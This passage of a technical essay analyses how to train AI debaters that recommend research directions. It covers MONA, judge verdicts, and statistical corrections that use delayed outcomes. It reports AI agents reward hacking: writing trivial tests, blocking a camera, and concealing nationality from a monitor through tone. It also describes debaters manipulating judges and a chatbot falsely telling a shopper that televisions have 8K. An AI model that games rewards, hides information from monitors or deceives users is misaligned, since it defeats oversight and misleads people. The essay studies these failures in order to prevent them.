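rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward from the environment and rᴬ is the approval. The overseer has to give rᴬ without observing what the action leads to.

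In a made-up example, an overseer rates a demanding success criterion at 0.8 and an easy one at 0.6. The agent then carries out the project, with a 30% chance of meeting the demanding criterion and a 90% chance of meeting the easy one, and success earns a reward of 1. With γ at 1, the expected totals are 1.1 for the demanding criterion and 1.5 for the easy one, so ordinary training teaches the agent to draft easy criteria. MONA uses the same ratings but compares only 0.8 with 0.6 when it updates the drafting step, so the agent learns to draft demanding criteria.

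Developers can implement this with existing software by cutting each recorded attempt into one-step episodes and adding the approval to each reward. Farquhar and colleagues also use causal diagrams to prove that an ordinary agent can gain by controlling all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent can gain only by controlling the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to make the overseer overrate its action.

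### What the agents learned in three environments

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it and then writes a program. Another copy of the model, whose weights stay fixed, rewards the tests for being valid and correct, but ignores whether they cover the problem. The program's reward is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length, and it counts ten times as much as the reward for the tests. Because the model was already good at such problems, Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

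After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, all ten tests used an already sorted list, and the program returned it unchanged. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and called Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, Farquhar and colleagues found that the MONA agent earned a lower reward than the ordinary agent but did better on hidden tests.

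The rating of the tests did not reward variety, so the agent probably wrote varied tests out of existing habit, which MONA preserved by removing the pressure to write narrow ones. A developer whose model starts with worse habits would need an overseer that also rates coverage.

In the second environment, the agent summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor penalises summaries that mention nationality. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicts the rewarded answer 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality is 0.4.

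The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, in a more doubtful tone than Welsh applicants with identical finances. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward to favour mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. The monitor had therefore not caused the concealment, which probably came from the model's existing reluctance to mention nationality.

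The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares in which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box, less 0.01 for each step, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a calculation of how much each action would help an agent that behaved as intended. In their released data, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time by the end of ordinary reinforcement learning and did the intended task 99.9% of the time by the end of training with MONA.

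They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Longer horizons made hacking more common. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

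In another test, the agent started with a policy that always hacked, and MONA trained it to do the intended task instead. The method can therefore remove existing hacking when the approval is accurate.

MONA earned less measured reward in these experiments, but the difference came from trivial tests, discrimination and a blocked camera. The experiments therefore do not measure the drawback that matters most to a laboratory, which is missing a good strategy that the overseer did not foresee. Each environment also contained a hack the researchers had planned for, and the language models took only two steps. A fourth environment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary reinforcement learning never settled on the collusion the researchers expected.

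### A debate verdict as approval

In a debate about research directions, the action is the recommendation, and the judge's verdict can serve as its approval. Before anyone knows the result, the judge must rate how much adopting the direction would improve the laboratory's prospects. The debate is meant to give the judge more foresight than it would have alone. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to require substantial resources, and mention prediction markets, tournaments and entire research projects as possible sources. They also suggest letting an agent explain its action before the overseer rates it, but warn that this makes single-step hacking more likely. In a debate, an opponent can challenge the explanation.

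The laboratory should ask the judge whether a plan would achieve what the laboratory wants by means it accepts, rather than how likely the plan is to meet the success criterion. If a judge asked for that probability saw that a plan would meet the criterion without producing anything useful, it would raise its forecast if it were honest. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar problem that could arise if a prediction market supplied the approval for loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high reward and so cause the overseer to approve the hack without knowing about it. The drawback of asking whether the plan is acceptable is that the laboratory cannot later score the answer against a recorded result, as it could a forecast.

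The laboratory also has to decide what counts as one step. A verdict at the end of a debate rewards all of a debater's speeches together, so it can reinforce a trick spread over several speeches, such as the Qwen critic's early agreement and last-turn attack. Rating each speech separately would remove the incentive to concede early to set up a later attack, but the judge would have to rate each one without knowing how the argument ends.

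An 18-month project is a very large step for a judge to assess. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate them accurately and the agent cannot do anything unacceptably dangerous within one. A laboratory could fund a project in three-month stages and hold a debate before each one. The judge may consider the results of the first stage when it rates the plan for the second, because they are part of the current state. But the laboratory must not use them to change the reward for the first plan, since that would again train the agent on results.

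### The limit set by the overseer's foresight

A MONA agent earns nothing extra for a good idea whose value the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's 37th move would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way. But they prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn after each action. If approval instead equals the future reward that an expert would earn after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert, so an agent can surpass its overseer by choosing better at each step.

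Both proofs assume that the overseer's estimates are accurate, but the AI judges tested on research proposals fell well short of that. If the judge undervalues a kind of research direction, MONA trains debaters to avoid it, no matter how often it would have succeeded. Debate can help if the proposer can explain the direction's merits in terms the judge can check.

Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and patch reward hacking. They recommend considering it when even rare disguised failures are unacceptable and monitors might miss some. On this reasoning, a laboratory has more reason to use MONA for alignment research than for ordinary projects, whose failures it can tolerate.

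In practice, approval would often come from a learned model that makes errors. Heath (2026) tested learned approval on a small scale in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. The approval was one classifier's predicted probability of intended behaviour minus another's predicted probability of hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, because the run lasted 1,536 steps and the original experiments lasted about a million.

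An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The classifiers also needed training examples in which the hacking was already identified. A developer who could supply them could already detect the hack, and MONA is supposed to make that detection unnecessary.

### Hacks that take only one step

MONA does not prevent single-step hacking. In the programming environment, the agent could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and MONA would have rewarded it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent. They recommend combining MONA with methods that help the overseer judge each step, and debate is one such method.

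The mathematics debates give some reason for caution about this reply. A person would easily have spotted Alice impersonating the judge, but the AI judge that set the reward did not. Whether single-step hacks are easy to detect therefore depends on the judge, and MONA relies on the debate to protect the judge.

A short horizon can also create problems of its own, but it protects the user in an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a paper about systems that can change what their users want. A recommender can push conspiracy theories at Bob, who rates the first push at −100 but later ones at +100, because by then he believes them. Leaving him alone earns 10 each time. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns more than pushing, 20 against 0. Over three, pushing earns more, 100 against 30.

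In another of their examples, a shorter horizon does harm. Clickbait gets more engagement now but makes users trust the recommender less, so a system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait and one that looks further does not. A debater trained on single verdicts could have the same problem. Overstating a proposal's prospects might win the current debate and make the judge more sceptical of later proposals, but the debater would never learn from that loss of trust.

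Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not guarantee against reward hacking. If the first step of a hack happens to earn high approval, a short-sighted agent may take it and then find the remaining steps. A model may also have habits from earlier training that lead it to hack even without a reward. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

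### When the overseer learns from results

MONA's protection weakens if approval depends on what happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan environment by having a frozen model read each summary and make the loan decision. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer cooperate with its own later step, but it learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, and nationality affected the decisions again.

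Ways of producing approval can be ranked by how much they depend on outcomes. One of the safest is for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be. Simulating the consequences is riskier, especially if the AI system itself acts in the simulation. The method that depends most on outcomes is to let the whole plan play out in reality and then calculate the approval from the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

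A predictor trained on the published record, such as one that forecasts citations or benchmark results, stays within MONA's rule as long as it is frozen, because it has learned from other people's research and has not observed the results of the debaters' own recommendations. Retraining it on the laboratory's projects as they finish would be natural, but this can bring back long-horizon optimisation, for reasons Carroll and colleagues explain in an appendix.

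Their argument is about recommender systems that predict a long-term measure, such as how long a user will keep watching after seeing a video. If Q̂ᵢ₋₁(s, a) is the latest prediction for showing video a to user s, the next version of the system always shows the video with the highest prediction:

πᵢ(s) = argmaxₐ Q̂ᵢ₋₁(s, a)

The company then records how long users watched, retrains the predictor on those records and repeats the process. Although each choice is optimized only one step ahead, retraining estimates the long-term value of choices under the current policy, and choosing the highest prediction improves on that policy. Repeating these two operations is a standard way to solve long-horizon problems. With accurate enough predictions, it converges to the same policy that reinforcement learning on the long-term measure would find.

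In the laboratory, the cycle could begin with a direction that met its criterion through an exploit nobody noticed. The retrained predictor would rate similar directions more highly, and the next debaters would learn to recommend them. After several rounds, the debaters could routinely exploit the criterion, even though no overseer had ever understood and approved the exploit.

Carroll and colleagues note that this convergence is hard to achieve in practice because accurate long-term predictions are difficult to obtain, the environment changes between rounds, and real recommenders filter and reorder their choices. Delay is a further obstacle for research directions. Because results arrive after 18 months, the laboratory could complete at most six rounds in a decade, each with about 60 new outcomes, which is too few to estimate the value of many different directions.

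The danger is greater if the laboratory retrains on quick proxies, such as weekly benchmark scores. Harm could also come long before convergence, since an easily found exploit might spread within a few rounds. The laboratory could break the cycle by retraining only on directions that people chose without the debaters' advice. The predictor would then never learn to favour the debaters' exploits, but it would not learn from their successes either.

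## Combining verdicts with outcomes and auditing the result

A laboratory could use both verdicts and outcomes by retraining the judge on outcomes as they arrive, correcting verdicts with the outcomes it has, rewarding early results, or having the judge rule again once there is more evidence. No published experiment appears to have tried any of these schemes on debaters, but they build on methods that researchers tested on other problems. The laboratory could instead keep outcomes out of training and use them only to audit the debaters, as Kenton and colleagues did with the answer key in mathematics.

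### Retraining the judge on resolved outcomes

In this scheme, the laboratory trains its debaters against a frozen judge, follows some of their recommendations and stores every debate. When a project reaches its 18-month check, the laboratory adds the stored debate and the result to a training set. Once a year it retrains the judge to forecast those results, using the negative Brier score as the reward, and then freezes it again for the next round of debater training. The laboratory must keep complete records and fund a few rejected directions chosen at random. Retraining corrects judge errors that show up in results, such as overrating ambitious plans.

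The correction comes late and rests on little data. The first year's 40 choices do not all resolve until month 30, so the debaters train for two and a half years before the judge has learned from a full year of results. Forty outcomes are enough to estimate how often the judge's confident verdicts are wrong, but not which kinds of direction it misjudges, because ten kinds would have about four outcomes each. A judge that has already learned from the published record, such as one trained on citations, has less to learn from the laboratory's own projects.

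Debaters also adapt to each new judge. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) considers a reward model that learns to give low scores to the policy training against it, and notes that training converges less easily when the reward model keeps changing. Too much pessimism also makes the policy avoid good behaviour. A judge retrained mostly on failed projects could similarly teach debaters to recommend only directions that resemble past successes. Kenton and colleagues expect repeated updates to a reward model to scale less well than debate, in which the model's own growing ability helps the judge.

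A version that takes less compute keeps the judge's parameters fixed and puts a few resolved cases in its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested how the mix of examples affects a judge that accepts or rejects answers. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose as much as 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus. When most were rejections, the rate stayed close to the consensus. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four different selections of them.

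Most research directions fail, so a laboratory's complete records would lean towards the harmless side. Records that omitted abandoned projects would lean towards acceptance. Balanced examples would wrongly suggest that half of all directions succeed, so the laboratory should state the real success rate in the prompt. The experiment did not cover judges that compare two options, as the laboratory's judge does.

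### Correcting verdicts with a few outcomes

The laboratory can instead keep its verdicts and use outcomes to measure how far off they are. The statistical tool is a control variate, a quantity that is cheap to measure and moves together with the one of interest. Here the verdict v is a control variate for the outcome o. For one version of the debater, the estimated success rate is

ō − β (v̄ₙ − v̄)

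where ō is the average of the n outcomes, v̄ₙ is the average verdict on those same n directions, and v̄ is the average verdict on all the debates the laboratory has staged. The weight β sets how much the verdicts count.

Suppose that 5 of 20 resolved directions succeeded, so ō is 0.25. The judge's average score was 0.60 for those 20 directions and 0.55 over 10,000 debates. Because the judge scored the resolved directions slightly higher than usual, the estimate falls to 0.225 with β at 0.5. The judge's general optimism cancels out because it raises both averages equally.

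Setting β to 1 gives prediction-powered inference, which *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains as a way to use machine predictions without assuming they are accurate. The estimate is then the average verdict on all debates, 0.55, minus the judge's average overestimate on the resolved ones, 0.35, or 0.20. This estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it noisier.

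Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, use the weight that minimises the variance, β = Cov(o, v) / Var(v). With very many verdicts, the variance of the estimate is then

(1 − ρ²) Var(o) / n

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and outcomes. To match a judge whose bias is 0.08, the laboratory needed 58 outcomes for each policy. A correlation of 0.5 cuts that to 44, and one of 0.8 cuts it to 21. In years of choices, 2.9 becomes 2.2 or about one, and the 18-month wait for the last result stays the same.

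When Zhou and colleagues had people and AI judges compare the answers of two language models, an off-the-shelf AI judge reduced the number of human ratings needed by up to 12.2%, and one fine-tuned on earlier human ratings reduced it by up to 24.8%. Since the reduction equals ρ², the best correlations were about 0.35 and 0.50. Predicting which answer a person prefers is probably easier than predicting the outcome of an 18-month project, so the laboratory should not plan on a correlation of 0.8.

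A judge's accuracy also gives a rough idea of its correlation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the exact variance for a judge that only accepts or rejects. With β at 1 and unlimited verdicts, it simplifies to

(e − (p − θ)²) / n

where e is the judge's error rate, p is the share of directions it accepts and θ is the true success rate. The table applies this to directions that succeed 20% of the time, with a judge equally accurate on successes and failures.

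| Judge's accuracy | Correlation with outcomes | Outcomes needed to match 100 uncorrected ones, β = 1 | The same with the best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 214 | 97 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 116 | 74 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 60 | 47 |

If its verdicts are given full weight, even a judge with 80% accuracy is worse than no judge. In theory, the best weight never does harm, but a judge with 60% accuracy helps very little even then. On TASTE, the best model agreed with expert researchers only 60% of the time.

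### When the correction fails

The research directions with known outcomes must be a random sample of those the verdicts cover. If the laboratory funds only directions the judge favors, it needs inverse-probability weighting to correct for the ones it passed over. Abandoned projects are a bigger problem, because whether a result is missing usually depends on what it would have been. Song and colleagues show that every method is then biased, including a plain average of the outcomes. The laboratory can avoid this by recording an abandoned project as having failed its criterion.

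The laboratory also has to estimate β from the same few outcomes. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced a tuned weight of this kind for prediction-powered inference, concluded that it always improves on using outcomes alone. That guarantee holds only for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens in small ones, where errors in estimating the weight can cost more than the verdicts contribute. For normally distributed data, the correlation has to exceed

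1 / √(n − 2)

before the correction helps, which is about 0.24 for 20 outcomes. Their formula for the variance raises the 44 and 21 outcomes above to about 46 and 25. Research outcomes are 0 or 1 rather than normally distributed, so these figures are a guide.

Reusing the outcomes to set the weight β also makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the outcomes in half, setting β on one half, estimating on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. This is safer but requires a stronger correlation, about 0.35 with 20 outcomes. In one of their tests, on protein-structure predictions whose correlation with the truth was 0.81, the split version beat the plain average only with about 20 or more outcomes.

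The hardest condition for a laboratory to meet is that the correlation stays the same while the debaters train. In the example above, the judge overestimated by 0.35 on debates that are now 18 months old. Suppose the debaters have since become more persuasive, raising the average verdict from 0.55 to 0.65, but the directions are no better. At full weight, the old correction gives 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, up from 0.20, so the laboratory would wrongly conclude that success had risen by 10 points.

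The laboratory can measure the correction again without waiting another 18 months. It has the current debaters argue about proposals whose results it already knows, then compares the new verdicts with those results. The results are still valid because only the speeches have changed. The debaters must not know the results, and the method does not cover new kinds of proposal that they have started to recommend.

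### From a corrected average to a reward

The correction estimates how well one version of the debater does on average, which is useful for choosing between versions. The correction is harder to use as a reward. Subtracting the judge's average overestimate from every verdict has no effect on training, because the baseline in the policy gradient already removes any constant.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, correct each reward individually. Their verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a right one with probability ρ₁. If R is the verifier's decision, 1 or 0, the corrected reward is

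(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ at 0.4 and ρ₁ at 0.2, the reward is 1.5 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection. A right answer then receives 1 on average and a wrong one 0, as it would from a perfect verifier. Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO would undo this correction when it rescales rewards within a group, so they use the corrected value directly in the update. They report that, in tests on mathematics with small models, this method performed nearly as well as training on clean rewards.

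They also update the error rate ρ₁ during training, using the number of answers a second verifier overturns when it re-checks a random share of those the first one rejected. A laboratory could similarly send a random share of rejected directions to a stronger judge, although that judge may share the first one's blind spots. Checking the rejected directions against real outcomes would mean funding them and waiting for the results.

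This method does not fix the errors caused by judge hacking, which matter most in debate. If the judge's error rates were the same for every speech, a right recommendation would earn 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.4 in the example above, so ordinary training would still push in the right direction, only more slowly. With judge hacking, the error rate depends on the speech. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their formula then corrects only an average error and leaves a bias. Removing that bias would require separate error rates for different kinds of speech, and so far more outcomes than the laboratory has. Corrected verdicts are therefore better suited to comparing debaters than to training them.

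### Rewarding milestones

A project produces evidence long before month 18, so the laboratory could reward a good pilot study at month 6. But a simple bonus could favour the worse research direction. Suppose direction A has a 90% chance of a good pilot and a 10% chance of success, while direction B has a 40% chance of a good pilot and a 30% chance of success. With a bonus of 0.5 for a good pilot and 1 for success, the expected reward is 0.55 for A and 0.50 for B, so training favours A even though B is more likely to succeed.

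Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add early rewards without this side effect. The developer picks a function Φ, called the potential, that gives every state of the project a number for how promising it looks. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When these rewards are discounted and summed over the project, the intermediate potentials cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With a final potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Later decisions can't change this term, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

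If a good pilot has a potential of 0.5 and every other state has zero, a good pilot adds 0.5 to the reward at month 6 and subtracts 0.5 at month 18. With γ at 1, A then earns 0.10 on average and B earns 0.30. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment. They cite a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalized for moving away, and learned to ride in circles.

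Potential-based shaping suits an agent that carries out the project, because the agent learns sooner which of its many decisions helped. RUDDER's redistributed rewards are closely related. Shaping does little for a debater that only makes the recommendation, because the extra rewards add up to a constant by the end of the project, and the debater learns no more than it would from the outcome alone. As with RUDDER, the guarantee is lost if the early reward is never subtracted at month 18, and easy pilots then earn extra reward again.

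### Predicting the final result from early ones

For a debater, the laboratory could replace the outcome with a prediction made from several early results. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) developed this idea for economic experiments in *The Surrogate Index*. From past cases in which both early and final results are known, the researcher estimates

h(s) = E[o | s]

the expected final outcome o given the early results s. In a new experiment, the researcher compares the average of h(s) between the groups without waiting for o. Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training programme in California. Its effect on employment over nine years could have been estimated after a year and a half, with standard errors 35% smaller.

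The method assumes that the early results capture everything about the choice that affects the outcome, so once the laboratory knows the pilot's result, knowing which direction it chose would not change the forecast. It also assumes that early and final results are related in the same way in the new projects as in the old ones.

Training can undermine both assumptions. Suppose that in past projects a good pilot led to success 44% of the time and a bad one 4%, so the index gives a reward of 0.44 or 0.04 at month 6. A direction whose pilot works 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.20. A debater can raise its average reward to 0.40 by recommending directions whose pilots work 90% of the time. If those pilots are easy and only 10% of the projects that pass them succeed, the true success rate is about 9%. The index was accurate when the laboratory fitted it and became inaccurate because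 the debaters trained on it. Adding more early results, such as a replication by a second team, makes the index harder to exploit, but fitting it then requires more completed projects.

Rewarding debaters for accurate forecasts of the milestones avoids this incentive, because they then gain nothing from an easy pilot. Lee and colleagues make a similar suggestion for event forecasters. They propose adding subquestions and auxiliary rewards, because a model can earn reward on a yes-or-no question without reasoning well. The laboratory could ask each debater for the probabilities that the pilot will replicate, that the cost will stay within budget, and that a rival method will do better by month 6, and score all three with the Brier rule. However, skill at forecasting pilots may not carry over to forecasting final results.

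### Judging again with new evidence

The judge can also rule a second time. At month 6, the laboratory gives it the two original proposals, the pilot data and anything other groups have published since, and asks which direction now looks better. The second verdict becomes the reward for the original speeches, or counts alongside the first one. Speeches that won by making promises lose their reward once evidence contradicts those promises. The laboratory can also learn about the rejected direction if other groups have tried it, which is not possible in a scheme that relies only on the laboratory's own projects.

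The closest experiment is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained chatbots to advise people on purchases, restaurants and courses. An immediate rating depends on the user's prediction of how things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. In the paper's shopping example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claims that two of the sets have it, although none does. The customer is pleased at first, then disappointed when the television arrives.

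Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the user's purchase and what happened next, and showed the simulation to the evaluator, also a language model, before it rated the advice. During ordinary training, satisfaction rose while the user's real benefit fell below zero, but both rose when training used simulated hindsight.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. They scored a purchase that missed the buyer's requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase between 0 and 1 depending on its price.

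| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two chatbots apart when they received the advice, and a judge at the end of a debate is in the same position. The result supports later verdicts in principle, but a shop has a hidden list of features that settles whether the advice was right, and research may have no equivalent. Liang and colleagues also caution that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex processes with many stages, which would include research projects.

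A laboratory could use real or simulated hindsight. Real hindsight brings in new facts, but it takes months and lets a debater gain from events after its speech, which is the long-horizon incentive that MONA removes. The debater's own model can influence the second verdict if it writes the progress report, so someone else should write it.

Simulated hindsight is available immediately. Liang and colleagues argue that it works even when the simulator makes mistakes, as long as the simulator does not see the chatbot's advice, because the chatbot then gains nothing by distorting that advice. In the laboratory, a simulator that reads the proposals without reading the debate would remove the reward for overselling, but not the reward for recommending whatever the simulator overrates. A simulator trained on the scientific literature probably overrates fashionable directions, as the judge does.

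### Keeping outcomes for the audit

Each scheme trains on outcomes, or on early evidence about them, so the laboratory needs other outcomes to check the result. Song and colleagues call using the same data twice "double-dipping" and show on housing data that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. In an extreme case, a judge retrained on 60 outcomes might memorise them all. Its error on those 60 projects would be zero, so the correction would subtract nothing, even though the judge could still overestimate every new project by 0.3.

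Cross-fitting avoids this for the judge. The laboratory divides the 60 outcomes into five groups of 12, trains five judges on four groups each, and tests each judge on the group left out of its training. The problem is harder to avoid for debaters, because training against a judge that learned from an outcome also passes some information about that outcome into their parameters. The laboratory therefore needs projects that neither the judge nor the debaters have learned from.

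Using an audit to choose between debaters also biases its estimate of the winner's success rate upward. Suppose five versions of the debater all recommend directions that succeed 20% of the time. If the laboratory has 20 outcomes for each version and keeps the version with the highest observed success rate, that rate will average about 31%. The laboratory would need fresh outcomes to learn that the true rate is 20%.

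*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, shows how to keep these uses apart. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce faults such as deception in small language models. For each fault, the agents optimised for three to five benchmarks and produced roughly 150 scored methods. The researchers warn that the best score among so many is too high. A further benchmark, which the agents never saw, was used to choose among the leading methods. The chosen method was then tested in simulated conversations using Petri, and the researchers did not use those results to select anything. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden data.

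The laboratory's equivalent would be to train on verdicts, choose a version using tasks with quick answers, and save research outcomes for the final audit. Reserving all 60 outcomes available after three years would take little away from training, because 60 are too few to teach a debater much. Telling a 30% success rate from a 20% one took 148 outcomes for each policy. But 60 are enough to detect a judge whose verdicts are no longer related to results. The control variate is still useful here because it makes the audit more precise without using outcomes for training.

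### Tracking agreement during training

The laboratory can save a copy of the debaters, called a checkpoint, at regular points in training and have each checkpoint debate the same resolved proposals. It then computes the correlation between verdicts and recorded results for each checkpoint. If the average verdict rises over training while the correlation falls, the debaters are learning to persuade the judge.

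A correlation of 0.5 measured on 60 projects has a standard error of about 0.10, so a collapse to zero would be obvious but a decline to 0.4 would not. The laboratory should also look at the trend rather than the level. In the experiments with a weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues found that how fast the judge deteriorated seemed to matter more than how accurate it was at the start. That may explain why a rebuttal nearly made up for the judge's weakness, since with a rebuttal the weakened judge deteriorated about as fast as the ordinary one.

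Old proposals cannot show whether the trained debaters now recommend kinds of research directions that the judge overrates. The laboratory therefore also has to follow up a random sample of the new recommendations, which takes 18 months.

### Quick answers and when to stop

The laboratory can get a warning from tasks with quick answers while training is still running. For example, it could hold a debate on whether removing a component will lower a model's score, run the test overnight and compare the result with the verdict. It could also use replications of recent experiments, gene experiments, forecasts that resolve within weeks and competition mathematics. With 400 tasks, the standard error of a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.04. The debaters must never train on these tasks, and debates about them should follow the same rules as debates about research directions.

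These tasks are good at catching tricks that work on any subject. Alice's impersonation of the judge spread to nearly every mathematics solution, and it would have spread to overnight experiments too. The tasks are poor at catching errors specific to research directions, such as overrating a fashionable field. The laboratory should also use several kinds of task. Chen and colleagues, who worked with the automated agents, found that optimising a single benchmark did not produce general improvement. They combined their benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any one fails to improve. A laboratory could likewise respond to its worst result on a quick task rather than to the average.

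Kenton and colleagues played different checkpoints against each other, which gives a signal without requiring known answers. Alice stopped improving against Bob at roughly the time accuracy levelled off. If that holds elsewhere, training after both debaters stop improving adds risk of judge hacking and little benefit. The evidence comes from one kind of problem, and the baseline without a critic doesn't provide this signal.

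It matters when training stops, because further optimisation can undo earlier gains. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the finding of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) that continuing to optimise a policy against an imperfect reward model eventually lowers the policy's quality by a better measure. It recommends testing the final system with human judgements not used in training.

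The laboratory should write its stopping rule before training begins, so that nobody can adjust it to fit a favourable run. A reasonable rule is to stop and return to the last good checkpoint when verdicts rise but agreement on any kind of quick task falls at two checkpoints in a row. The laboratory should also stop when the cross-play results have been flat for several checkpoints. The audit on research outcomes comes too late to stop the run, but the laboratory can use it to decide whether to keep using the debaters and whether to trust the same debate rules and judge for the next run.

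### Matching a scheme to the laboratory

The table gives a starting point for different situations. Its thresholds are judgements based on the arithmetic above, because no experiment has compared these schemes on debaters.

| Resolved outcomes | Delay | Judge | Cost of a wrong choice | Scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 60 | 18 months or more | Accuracy unknown | Wasted time and money | Train on verdicts with an opponent, stop on quick tasks, keep every outcome for the audit |
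| Fewer than 60 | Years, or no result at all | Weak | Severe, as in alignment research | Approval of short stages with human review, outcomes only for the audit |
| 60 to 300 | 18 months | Correlation with outcomes above 0.5 | Wasted time and money | Train on verdicts, choose between debaters with corrected verdicts, audit on separate outcomes |
| 60 to 300 | 18 months, with telling results by month 6 | Weighs evidence well but forecasts badly | Wasted time and money | Second verdict at month 6, plus rewards for forecasting milestones |
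| Several hundred or more | Months | Correlation with outcomes below 0.5 | Moderate | Retrain the judge on a random two-thirds of outcomes and audit on the rest |
| Thousands | Days or weeks | Any | Low | Train forecasts directly on outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and audit on later ones |
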